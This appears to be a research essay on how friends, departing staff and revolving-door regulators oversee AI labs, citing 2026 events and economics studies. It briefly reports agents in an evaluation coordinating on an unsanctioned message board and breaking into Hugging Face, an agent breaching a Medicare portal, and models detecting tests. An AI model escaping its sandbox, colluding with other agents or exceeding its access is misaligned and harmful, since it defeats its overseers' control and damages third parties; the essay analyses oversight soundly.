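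OpenAI's founders also found Zilis's connection to Musk useful, and relied on her to pass messages when relations with him became strained. "Candidly they were kind of bad at speaking together sometimes," she testified (Hinchliffe, 2026, *Shivon Zilis was caught between Elon Musk, OpenAI, and motherhood*). Both sides thus knowingly used her as a broker, at least for a while. She also asked Musk how to keep the information coming, which the founders may not have expected, though they presumably expected her to tell him things.

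There is no public evidence that anything Zilis told Musk made OpenAI's models safer, though the arrangement closely resembled the informal oversight that concerned insiders might provide. Zilis had inside knowledge and a strong tie to Musk, a powerful outsider who said he cared about AI safety, and offered to keep him informed. Musk's reply was about hiring OpenAI's staff. He later founded xAI, and OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports that Altman accused him in court of trying to poach OpenAI's employees.

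A lab therefore has a legitimate reason to worry about staff who confide in outsiders, even outsiders who talk about safety. The insider may not know how her friend will use what she says, and a friend with no competing business today may start one later. This risk is harder to manage when the relationship is secret. Open Philanthropy published its staff's relationships with OpenAI researchers in 2017, so readers could make allowances for them. OpenAI's board could not make such allowances for Zilis until 2022, and the 2018 messages stayed sealed until a judge released them in October 2025, as MLex's *Former OpenAI board member Zilis releases chats with Musk* (2025) noted.

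Musk had a rival's motives, but his lawsuit still produced much of the sworn evidence about OpenAI's board. His lawyers obtained Sutskever's deposition and played Toner's to the jury. OpenAI's lawyers used the same proceedings to expose Musk's messages with Zilis, so the case revealed more than either side had volunteered.

### Incidents that no friend seems to have revealed

Known cases like these are a biased sample. A fairer test is to start with serious incidents that became public another way and look for signs that outsiders had already heard about them from friends. Two incidents from 2026 involved OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own.

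In July, agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. In June, an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

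No public record appears to show that an outside critic heard about either incident privately before its official disclosure. The Medicare breach looks like the more important failure. For about three months, any OpenAI employee who knew of it could have told a friend, who could have alerted the Australian authorities. Either nobody did, or the warning had no visible effect. How serious the failure was depends on how many employees knew and how early.

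The lack of a record is weak evidence that no one talked. Suppose that friends outside hear early about half of all such incidents, and that one in ten of those conversations later becomes public. Each incident would then have a 5% chance of leaving a record of a private tip, and the chance of finding none for two incidents would be about 90%, compared with 100% if friends never heard anything. Without a record, though, nobody can cite these incidents as successes for the informal channel.

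The Hugging Face case also suggests a limit on what friends can contribute. An employee might have told a critic that some agents had escaped their test and attacked another company, but she could hardly have described from memory how 1,200 agents behaved, or why. METR's investigators could study that behaviour systematically. As agents do more of the work inside labs, more of what overseers need to know may be in records too long for any employee to read. A friend could still help by telling an investigator that there is something to look for.

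In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the break-in, the Los Angeles Times reported. The case could make more private messages public, as Musk's lawsuit did.

### How a reporter found the insiders at Theranos

Theranos, a California company founded by Elizabeth Holmes, said it could run many medical tests on a few drops of blood. John Carreyrou, the Wall Street Journal reporter who exposed the company, describes in his book *Bad Blood* (2018) how a small group of outsiders led him to his first important source.

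Richard Fuisz, a doctor and inventor, was a former neighbour and friend of Holmes's family who had since fought a bitter patent lawsuit with Theranos. He got to know two other sceptics. Phyllis Gardner, a professor of medicine at Stanford, had met Holmes as a student and told her that an early idea of hers would not work. Rochelle Gibbons was the widow of Ian Gibbons, a senior Theranos scientist who had told her about problems with the technology before he died in 2013. All three had personal reasons to doubt the company, but none could prove what was happening in its laboratory.

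Late in 2014, Adam Clapper, a pathologist in Missouri, questioned Theranos's claims on his blog, and Fuisz contacted him. Soon afterwards, Fuisz noticed that a former director of the Theranos laboratory had viewed his LinkedIn profile. Fuisz messaged him, and the man phoned back. Clapper passed the lead to Carreyrou, whom he had helped with an earlier story. The former director agreed to talk to Carreyrou in confidence, and other former employees followed.

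Personal ties were essential early in this chain and mostly absent later. Gibbons, an insider, had confided his doubts about the company to his wife, and Fuisz had taken an interest in it because of his old connection to the Holmes family. But the decisive source came through a LinkedIn message between strangers. The sceptics helped mainly by being known as sceptics, so that a worried insider could find them. Critics of AI labs may be useful in the same way, even to employees they have never met.

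Fuisz also had a grudge, much as Musk had a competing business, so Carreyrou looked for sources who had worked in Theranos's laboratory and checked what they told him. He also had his own blood tested by Theranos and a conventional laboratory and compared the results.

His first article appeared in October 2015. Shortly before, Erika Cheung, a former employee, had complained to the federal regulator of medical laboratories, and inspectors had visited soon after. Theranos later voided two years of results from its own machines, and in 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of fraud. The sceptics were only partly responsible for these outcomes, because Cheung's complaint went through a formal channel to officials who could enter the building.

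A much closer tie had already failed as oversight at Theranos. Tyler Shultz, a young employee, told his grandfather George Shultz, a former US secretary of state who sat on the company's board, that its tests were unreliable. George Shultz believed the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, instead. He had a first-hand witness in his own family and a director's right to ask questions, but he also admired the person he was supposed to oversee.

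## What staff take with them when they leave a lab

Erika Cheung and a laboratory director helped expose Theranos, and both had left the company before they spoke to outsiders. Similarly, AI lab staff who leave over safety know how the lab works, are freer to criticise it, and still have friends inside. But when they leave, the lab loses people who might have objected to its next decision.

### Seven departures

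The table lists seven people who spoke publicly about the dangers of AI when they left OpenAI or Anthropic. Most of it is based on their own statements, but the entry for David Robinson is based on *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, by Digital Market Reports (October 2026). The list is incomplete. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, notes that researchers have also resigned from Google over safety, and some people leave labs without giving a reason.

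| Who left, and when | Stated reason | New facts or judgements | Where next | Traceable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, April 2024 | Lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly as AI approached human level | Both; he later described an unapproved test of GPT-4 | Founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group | Drew attention to OpenAI's exit contracts |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | Mostly judgements | Anthropic | OpenAI dissolved his team |
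| Miles Brundage, OpenAI, October 2024 | Wanted independence and more freedom to publish | Judgements | Independent policy research | OpenAI split up his team |
| Steven Adler, OpenAI, announced January 2025 | Fear of the pace of AI development | Judgements | Independent writing | None clear |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | A world "in peril" from AI and other causes | Judgements | Said he hoped to study poetry | None clear |
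| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Labs are "gambling with our lives" | Judgements, which serving colleagues endorsed | Said he was leaving the industry | Calls for action in Congress |
| David Robinson, OpenAI, by early October 2026 | A "broken" culture | Judgement | Unclear | A public reply from OpenAI |

Of the seven, only Kokotajlo seems to have revealed a specific event that others could check. He told The New York Times about Microsoft's unapproved test of GPT-4 in India (*OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance*, 2024), and Helen Toner later partly confirmed this under oath.

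The others may well have known specific things without disclosing them. Duties of confidentiality usually outlast the job, and it is safer to publish an opinion of a lab than to describe what happened there. Robinson is the most striking case because he had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and presumably knew what they left out, but his public complaint was about culture. Outsiders can't check that complaint, or OpenAI's reply that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary.

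### How quickly inside knowledge dates

Knowledge of past events stays useful for a long time. Kokotajlo spoke about the test in India roughly a year and a half after it happened, which was far too late to affect the release of GPT-4 but still good evidence of whether the companies followed their own rules. Accounts of how leaders behave also stay useful. In June 2025 two watchdog groups published *The OpenAI Files*, a collection of documents and insiders' accounts that concentrates on OpenAI's leadership. According to *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025), much of the material had already appeared in the press. Some of the disputes in the collection were more than a year old by then.

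Knowledge of current work goes out of date much faster. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI told reporters that eleven days earlier it had started training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model. Someone who had left in July might have known about the plan, but not how the training was going or what the staff thought of it.

Coxon illustrates the problem too. He said he had been at Anthropic for four months when he resigned, so he must have left OpenAI around May, before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. He could describe OpenAI's culture before the attack, but he had no first-hand knowledge of how the company behaved during or after it.

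Suppose that each month a tenth of what a former employee still knows accurately about a lab's practices goes out of date. About 53% would be accurate after six months, 28% after a year and 8% after two years. The rate is invented and probably differs between subjects. The former employee has no way of telling which parts are out of date. He may say confidently that the lab allows two weeks for safety tests, not knowing that it changed the rule in the spring, whereas a critic who had never worked there would have asked what the rule was.

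### Keeping in touch

Friends still at the lab can bring a former colleague up to date in a few words. If a friend says that a release "went the way the last one did", the former colleague may understand that managers shortened the tests and overruled the person who complained. A critic who had never worked there would need the whole story. The laser builders who telephoned a working laboratory with follow-up questions had a similar advantage, because they already knew most of what the other person was talking about.

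Contact may also fade for good reasons. Once a leaver has attacked the company in public, anyone seen having lunch with him may come under suspicion when a story leaks. OpenAI had already removed Nathan Labenz from its team of outside testers for discussing GPT-4 with other people. If the leaver joins a rival, as Leike did, his old teammates have another reason to be careful. So someone who resigns quietly might hear more from inside than a public critic would, although a worried stranger can find the critic more easily. No study seems to have measured how often former lab staff talk about work with those who stayed.

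### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 in seven posts on X. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, and had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He said the companies were racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that the people building it sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

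Coxon distinguished between his two employers. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. In his view, Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to act responsibly. He suggested that the remedy might include a temporary ban on making models more capable. Coxon did not call the safety work at either company fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He complained that it was too weak for the pressure it was under.

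Critics questioned Coxon's experience. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduces a post in which the political scientist Ian Bremmer replied that he was surprised by so definite a conclusion "after six weeks on the job". Coxon told Mills that he had been there for four months, and that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI. Giving up the shares is decent evidence that he meant what he said, but not that he was right, and four months in pretraining is a short time to learn how a company makes its safety decisions.

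Two current Anthropic employees then publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger leads the company's research on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what its developers intend. He wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads a team called Cognitive Oversight, stressed that he was speaking only for himself. He said that more senior employees were more concerned, and that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

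Coxon's first post had more than 100 million views by the next day and 169 million by 13 September. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), puts the figures at about 6 million for Leike's resignation and about 1 million for Sharma's, and attributes the difference to replies from Coxon's colleagues. Colleagues had mostly stayed silent when earlier staff left. That explanation is plausible, but the audience had also changed. Over the summer both OpenAI and Anthropic had announced that their models had broken out of tests and into real computer systems, as Huamani (2026) noted in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. Coxon had also told a reporter in advance, since The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting him 18 minutes before his first post. The public record doesn't show whether any friend outside the lab helped him decide.

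Within days, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action, Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Representative Ted Lieu promoted his existing bill to require a "kill switch", and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee. The Republican leaders of Congress showed no sign of urgency, and the House had only four more working days before the November election. Hallas (2026) wrote in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* that President Donald Trump had largely dismissed concerns about AI as fearmongering. Even one senior Democrat told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong."

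Some of this would have happened anyway, since Sanders was already drafting his bill. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) shows that Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI by early December. The traceable political effect is attention, and perhaps a better chance for a select committee.

Anthropic gave CBS a bland official statement that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further. He published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September, and told CNN the next day, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." In an interview for CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he said that the industry had lied about the risks for too long. But he wrote in the essay that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", so he shared Coxon's diagnosis without accepting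 the ban. paddo concludes that agreeing with Coxon required no sacrifice from Anthropic. That is a little harsh, because a company preparing to sell shares to the public has to face the consequences of what its chief executive says about its product. But the public record doesn't show that Anthropic changed any decision because Coxon resigned.

### What people learned from it

Coxon's posts did not describe any event that the labs had concealed. He told Mills he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and that his fear was about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also said that models knowing when they are being tested was now a daily part of the work, but the labs' safety reports had described this for at least a year. The companies had disclosed the summer's break-ins themselves.

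Even the extinction estimate was not very new. In a 2022 AI Impacts survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent saw a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad, and a 10% chance when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI. As for the missing plan, Adler had written in January 2025 that no lab had a solution to alignment.

The new information came mainly from people who had stayed. When a former employee says that a lab has no plan, readers can suspect that he is bitter or out of date. They can't easily suspect that of Hubinger, whose job is to find the plan. The formal channels were also unlikely to produce his statement, because safety frameworks and incident reports don't cover how frightened the staff are.

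This is evidence about opinion, and it doesn't come from a random sample of Anthropic's staff, because Hubinger and Marks both work on safety. Marks's claim about seniority needs a survey to back it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took a sensible position in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), rejecting the extinction forecast as fantasy but valuing the thread for showing what people at the two companies were thinking.

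Mowshowitz called the episode a preference cascade, in which many people privately hold a view but keep quiet because they believe they would be alone in voicing it. Once one person speaks and a few join in, the rest find that speaking has become much safer. If that is what happened, critics with friends at Anthropic had probably heard these fears in private long before September, though this is a guess, since nobody has published those conversations. The concern would then have spread outside the lab without much visible result, and Congress responded only after named employees spoke on the record.

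### The July letter

Two months earlier, in July 2026, insiders had spoken out together without resigning. More than 1,300 employees of frontier labs, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter calling for tools to slow the pace of automated AI development. Nolan connects the growing concern among staff with the labs' decisions to pause some training that summer. The labs were also investigating their models' break-ins then, which would have been reason enough to pause.

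There seems to be no record of how the letter spread between competing companies. It may well have passed between former colleagues, since many senior researchers have worked at more than one lab, but a public website and a few organisers would also explain it. The order of the signatures could help settle this. If the letter spread through personal ties, the first people to sign at each new lab should have been unusually likely to have shared an earlier employer with someone who had already signed.

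Some of the 1,300 people will have signed because they had reached the same conclusion on their own, and others because a friend whose judgement they trusted had signed. The signatures are therefore not 1,300 independent assessments of the danger, but they do show that many employees were willing to tell their employers that they wanted the option of slowing down.

### Whether concerned staff should go

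Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, addressed a public letter in October 2026 to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". In *Bengio* (2026), published by Transformer, he told researchers that if they truly put safety first, it was time to leave frontier AI companies. As an outside critic, he was using his personal ties to send an argument into the labs rather than to get information out.

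His best argument comes from his own career. For years he dismissed colleagues' warnings because he loved his research, and he believed what he needed to believe to continue it. He thinks lab staff are at risk of the same motivated reasoning. He also thinks safety teams are not slowing the race enough, partly because safety work sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. Coxon had told Time that the resulting mood was one "of almost resignation", in which people keep their heads down and try to make their own piece of work safe. Leaving also takes skilled workers out of the race and lets them speak more freely. Brundage gave similar reasons in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* (2024), where he wrote that it is difficult to be impartial about an organisation while working there.

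Bengio is also recruiting. He runs LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and he wrote that it and similar groups lack time and "people like you". That gives him an interest in the career advice he offers, though it doesn't make him wrong. He also concedes the other side's main point, that insiders have "vastly more information and resources than the public does".

Staff who stay can see a bad decision coming and argue against it while it is still easy to change. They can also use the internal reporting line and sign letters as employees. Hubinger's statement carried weight because he still had his job. If everyone who shares his fears resigns, the labs will build the same models with people who worry less. Some in the AI safety community call this evaporative cooling, after the way a liquid cools as its fastest molecules escape.

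There is some evidence of cooling at OpenAI. CNBC reported in *OpenAI dissolves team focused on long-term AI risks* (2024) that the company had dissolved the team Leike led with Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI also distributed most of Brundage's team among other groups when he left. These changes may have been planned already, and members of a dissolved team can stay at the company. After two years of well-publicised departures, the labs also still had no shortage of people willing to sign a letter raising concerns.

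Departures also change how likely later problems are to leak, and a variation on the earlier calculation shows how. Start with the same 20 insiders, two ties each and a 2% chance of telling per tie. Now let some of them resign and become critics, each staying friends with half of those who remain. Every departure removes an insider but gives some of the others one more critic to talk to. If m people leave, the number of ties between insiders and critics is

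(20 − m) × (2 + m/2)

The middle column of the table shows the chance that a critic then hears of a new problem. The right-hand column covers the case where only eight of the 20 would ever talk, with a 5% chance per critic, and everyone who leaves is one of those eight.

| Insiders who leave | All 20 equally willing to talk | Only eight would ever talk, and the leavers are among them |
|---|---|---|
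| 0 | 55% | 56% |
| 2 | 66% | 60% |
| 4 | 73% | 56% |
| 6 | 76% | 40% |
| 8 | 77% | 0% |

All these numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the first few departures can help outsiders learn more, and how quickly that benefit runs out if the people who leave are the ones who would have talked. That condition seems realistic, since worry about safety is a reason both to resign and to tell a friend. The calculation ignores problems that a concerned employee would have prevented by objecting in a meeting.

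The answer probably differs from person to person. Bengio's argument is stronger for someone like Coxon, whose work made models more capable, than for someone who runs safety tests and whose replacement might run fewer. But his letter will probably persuade safety researchers first, because they already agree with most of it.

Several kinds of evidence could narrow the disagreement. Labs could publish how often staff objections delayed or changed a release, which would show whether staying achieves anything. If objections almost never had an effect, Bengio's case would be very strong. Repeated anonymous surveys could track whether remaining staff and leavers' replacements are becoming less worried. The survey that AIWI has designed for staff at six companies could supply a first measurement if it includes a question about this. Researchers could also check whether teams that lost their most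 concerned members later ran fewer tests or recorded fewer objections than similar teams that kept them.

To assess the effects of leaving, someone would need to follow former staff for a few years and check whether they produced research, laws or disclosures that they could not have produced from inside, and how much they still heard from old colleagues. Coxon's posts were three months old in early December 2026, so it was too soon to judge.

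## Evidence from people who move between regulators and industry

Some AI lab staff later work for a government, and some officials who have tested AI models later join a lab. Economists have studied this "revolving door" in other industries for decades, because public records often show what a regulator decided and where she worked before and afterwards. Their research can therefore measure how a tie to a company affects an overseer's judgement, although the tie is usually a job and not a friendship, where conversations leave no such record.

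### Capture, expertise and contacts

The capture view is that regulators go easy on companies that might hire them or that they came from. The expertise view is that the prospect of an industry job makes regulators work harder, because employers want people who have proved their skill, and that regulators from industry know better where to look for problems. The contacts view is that companies pay former officials mainly for the people they know, so an official should become less valuable to a company when those people leave their posts.

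Charles-Cadogan (2026), in *A Regulator's Career Option*, expresses the capture view mathematically by comparing the chance of an industry job to a stock option. If the job would pay a share α of the company's value V, and the regulator's current job is worth K to her, the opportunity is worth αV − K when that is positive and zero otherwise, because she can stay where she is.

In an invented example where V is $50 billion, α is 0.001% and K is $300,000, she would gain $200,000 by moving. If the company takes more risk, so that V is equally likely to end up at $20 billion or $80 billion, she would gain $500,000 by moving in the good case and stay put in the bad one, an average gain of $250,000. She is better off even though the company's expected value hasn't changed, so she has a reason to tolerate the risk. Charles-Cadogan does not claim that all regulators behave this way, but AI labs pay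 staff partly in shares, so anyone hoping to work at one could have a similar incentive.

### Regulators who later join industry

Some of the best support for the expertise view comes from the courts. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) studied 284 civil cases that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought over misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. They traced the careers of the 336 SEC lawyers involved, about 31% of whom later joined private law firms. They counted enforcement as tougher if the SEC collected more money, the case also led to criminal proceedings, or the SEC charged the chief executive personally.

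SEC lawyers who left for firms that often defend clients against the agency had been tougher than their colleagues. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile for SEC work, by the researchers' measure, rather than at the median was associated with 28% higher damages in their SEC cases. Criminal proceedings were also 6.8% more likely, and charges against the chief executive 7.4% more likely. The researchers found little sign that lawyers who left for other good firms had been tougher. This is evidence against the explanation that abler lawyers simply win more and receive better job offers, which should apply to those lawyers too.

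The study did find some leniency. A few outcomes were weaker when the lawyers who later joined these specialist firms had worked in Washington near senior SEC officials, or when the firms employed many former SEC staff. Contacts were probably most valuable in these situations.

The study covers only cases the SEC had decided to bring, so it would miss a favour that stopped a case from being filed. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at a watchdog group, raised this objection in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*. His group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff "long before an investigation got to the litigation stage". deHaan and colleagues offer indirect reassurance. They looked separately at cases with heavy press coverage, which the SEC could hardly have dropped, and found no sign of milder charges there.

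Banking regulators also seem to fit the expertise view. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) uses about 34,000 online CVs of people who had worked for American banking regulators. More regulators left for industry when and where enforcement was strict, whereas fewer should have left if banks rewarded leniency with jobs. The researchers call this evidence somewhat naive, because it tracks whole groups of staff and could miss favours by individuals. They also point out that regulators who expect to sell their knowledge of the rules have a reason to make the rules complicated.

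Patent examiners behaved much more as the capture view predicts. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked more than a million American patent applications to the examiners who decided them. Examiners often leave for much better-paid jobs at law firms that file applications for inventors. Those who left had granted 12.6–17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them. The result held after adjusting for how generous each examiner was in general and how successful each firm was. Since the patent office assigns applications to examiners almost at random, the examiners are unlikely to have picked easy cases from these firms.

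An examiner might have granted more patents to the firm she later joined simply because she liked its work. To test this, Tabakovic and Wollmann looked at other firms that might have hired her, reasoning that people tend to look for jobs in a particular area. Grant rates were 6.2–11% higher for firms in the same ZIP code as the eventual employer, and the favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Examiners who later left were also more generous to firms near their old university, which were more likely to hire them, while examiners who stayed in government were not. Later patents cited the favoured patents 21–27% less often, which suggests they were of lower quality. This pattern doesn't require an explicit deal, because it would also appear if examiners merely avoided annoying possible employers.

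Favouritism may also be brief. Charles-Cadogan cites a finding that US communications commissioners who took industry jobs had increased their support for the industry by nearly 11% in their last year in office. In *Caught in the Revolving Door*, Katic and Kim (2024) studied officials who left the US Department of Agriculture for the agricultural biotechnology companies it regulated. The companies did better with the regulator, but mostly in the period just before the official moved. A study that averaged over the official's whole career could easily miss such a brief effect.

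A person can be skilled at evaluating companies and still be lenient toward a future employer. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe research on credit-rating analysts, who judge how likely borrowers are to repay. Analysts gave slightly higher ratings to companies they later worked for, by roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. In one of the two groups studied, the analysts who made such moves were also more accurate overall.

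### What companies get from former officials

Companies that hire former officials may gain knowledge, influence or both. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) studied American financial firms that hired former regulators as executives between 2001 and 2015. A firm's shares rose by 0.6% on average, relative to its industry, when it announced such a hire. In the next quarter, its firm-specific share price volatility fell by about 7.5% of the average level. Its debt also fell relative to its size. The researchers found little evidence of lower fines or less regulatory action in the two years before or after the hire.

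Firms didn't become safer in this way when they hired executives with no regulatory experience, or former officials of an agency that didn't regulate them. This fits the idea that the new executives understood what their old agency wanted. But a regulator may already have told the firm to reduce its risks, and the firm may have hired an expert to help, in which case the regulator's pressure would explain part of the improvement. Shive and Forster could see only public enforcement, so they conclude only that any trading of favours "is not flagrant".

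Contacts appear to matter more in Japan, where officials usually retire at around 60 and take a second job. Incerti (2025), in *How firms, bureaucrats, and ministries benefit from the revolving door*, used a decade of records on the first job each civil servant took after leaving government. Companies that hired senior officials from the elite economic ministries received more government loans in later years. Non-profits with former officials as directors won more valuable contracts, and those contracts showed financial irregularities that similar non-profits' contracts did not. Incerti's interviewees often said that former officials had useful connections but lacked technical or managerial skill.

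About half of the officials joined public corporations or non-profits, many of which depend on government money. Incerti argues that ministries create some of these jobs because the promise of a comfortable second career helps them recruit staff at modest salaries. Companies' wish for influence therefore only partly explains why former officials are hired.

The clearest test of the contacts view is a 2012 study by Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen of former congressional staff who had become lobbyists. According to Incerti's summary, the money these lobbyists brought in fell sharply when the politician they had worked for left office, an event they didn't control. They still knew how Congress worked, so clients must have been paying largely for access to that politician.

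The same could happen to a critic whose knowledge of a lab comes from one friend there. If the friend resigns, the critic keeps his general understanding of the lab but loses his source of news. A critic who understands the technical work well enough to learn from public documents would lose less.

*Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2025) examined 12,869 firms and found that they were more likely to win US government contracts after appointing recent former regulators. Emery and Faccio interpret this mainly as a sign of useful knowledge. But some contracts later became more expensive through renegotiation, so taxpayers didn't always benefit from that knowledge.

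### Regulators who came from industry

A former lab employee who becomes an outside evaluator is more like a regulator hired from industry than one hoping to join it. *Conflicted Regulators* (Kubic, Toynbee and Silva, 2024) studied more than 250 SEC accountants who review companies' financial statements. Many came from the four largest accounting firms, and some reviewed statements that their old firm had audited.

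The researchers focused on statements that companies later had to correct, so they knew there was an error to find. *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*, from the McCombs School of Business, reports the final results. Teams with no connected reviewer flagged the error 32% of the time, compared with 16–19% for teams with one. An earlier draft also found that connected teams caught fewer errors, but the size of the gap is less certain, since the draft said they were about 30% less likely to catch an error and the newer figures imply 40–50%.

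Connected reviewers asked fewer questions about the parts of the accounts that turned out to be wrong, and they pushed back less when a company replied. Toynbee suspects that the bias is unconscious. The reviewers were checking their old firm's clients, not the firm itself, and had no personal stake in the outcome. They may have trusted the audit because they remembered how carefully they and their colleagues used to work.

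Other research on industry backgrounds is mixed. deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and those who hadn't, though they had only 195 observations. Charles-Cadogan cites a European study that found banks grew faster and held less regulatory capital, their cushion against losses, when former financial executives sat on their supervisor's board.

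The results for SEC lawyers and accountants can be reconciled because deHaan and colleagues asked whether lawyers from industry were softer in general, whereas Kubic and colleagues asked whether accountants were softer on clients of their own former firm. Industry experience could make a regulator better at most of her work but too soft on her former firm's clients.

This matters for AI because there are few frontier labs, and many of their senior researchers have worked at more than one. As an invented example, suppose a reviewer without industry experience catches 50% of serious problems, while one with experience catches 60% at companies where she has never worked but only 35% at a former employer. If the experienced reviewer oversees 100 companies and used to work at one of them, she catches nearly 60% overall. If she oversees only four, she catches about 54%. If she used to work at two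 of those four, she catches 47.5%, which is worse than the reviewer with no experience.

### Why the findings differ

| People studied | Evidence of skill or useful knowledge | Evidence of leniency or favours |
|---|---|---|
| SEC lawyers who later joined law firms | Those who joined SEC specialists had been tougher | Some weaker outcomes where contacts mattered most |
| Banking regulators | More left for industry when enforcement was strict | None found, but the data could miss individual favours |
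| Patent examiners | Not measured | More patents, of lower quality, for later employers |
| Credit-rating analysts | One group was more accurate overall | Slightly higher ratings for later employers |
| Financial firms that hired ex-regulators | Firms became less risky | Little sign of lower fines |
| Japanese officials | Interviewees doubted their technical skill | More loans and contracts for new employers |
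| SEC accountants from large accounting firms | Presumed, but not measured | Missed more errors at their old firm's clients |

Part of the difference is that toughness helps a regulator's job prospects only if it hurts someone other than her potential employer. An SEC lawyer who wins a large penalty hurts the defendant, not the law firm she hopes to join, and may even create demand for that firm's services. But a patent examiner who rejects an application directly disappoints the firm that might hire her.

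Visibility matters too. Courts, journalists and opposing lawyers watch a fraud case, while a patent examiner makes many small decisions that few people check. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe supervisors' approval of those decisions as mostly a "rubber stamp". The same contrast could apply to AI critics. An evaluator can earn respect, even at the lab, for a published report on a model's flaws, but nobody sees him decide not to ask an awkward question.

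The studies also make different comparisons. Regulators who leave may differ from those who stay in ways unrelated to job offers, so researchers learn more from events that suddenly change the value of leaving. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, found that senior SEC lawyers increased their enforcement when a restriction on later employment began to cover them in 2014, which suggests that hopes of an outside job had been making them more lenient.

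That result seems to contradict deHaan and colleagues, but both could be right. The toughest lawyers may get the best offers from specialist firms, while the average lawyer still avoids some fights that could damage her prospects. The two studies also cover different years and groups of lawyers. Seniority doesn't resolve the conflict either, because Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang (2024), in *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway*, found that senior regulators who moved between government and industry regulated more actively and enforced the rules more strictly.

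### Waiting periods and rotation

The US government imposes a cooling-off period on senior staff who leave. For a year they may not contact their old agency on behalf of someone else, though they can still give advice behind the scenes. The rule covers anyone whose basic pay reaches a threshold ($172,400 in 2021).

Kalmenovitz and colleagues found in pay records covering 22 million federal employees that many kept their salaries just below the threshold. The pattern was significant in 33 agencies, where an estimated 49% of staff responded to the incentive and gave up about $6,400 in pay on average. At the SEC, which was exempt until 2013, the pattern appeared only after the exemption ended. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* found the same behaviour among congressional staff after a 2007 law introduced a similar threshold.

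The ban has some effect, since people give something up to avoid it. But because they can avoid it, making it longer may achieve little. Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimated with an economic model that a two-year ban would reduce leniency by only 0.5% and the supply of people willing to work for the government by 0.13%. Removing the ban would increase leniency by 1.7%. They suggest that better supervision inside agencies might do more.

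Waiting periods for people who arrive from industry may be more promising, though a year looks too short. The SEC seems to avoid obvious conflicts at first. New reviewers had a 3% chance of being assigned a company their old firm had audited, but this rose to 25% in the second year. The bias was strongest in their first three to five years, so the protection largely disappeared while it was still needed. Toynbee acknowledges that a longer wait would be hard for an agency with few staff.

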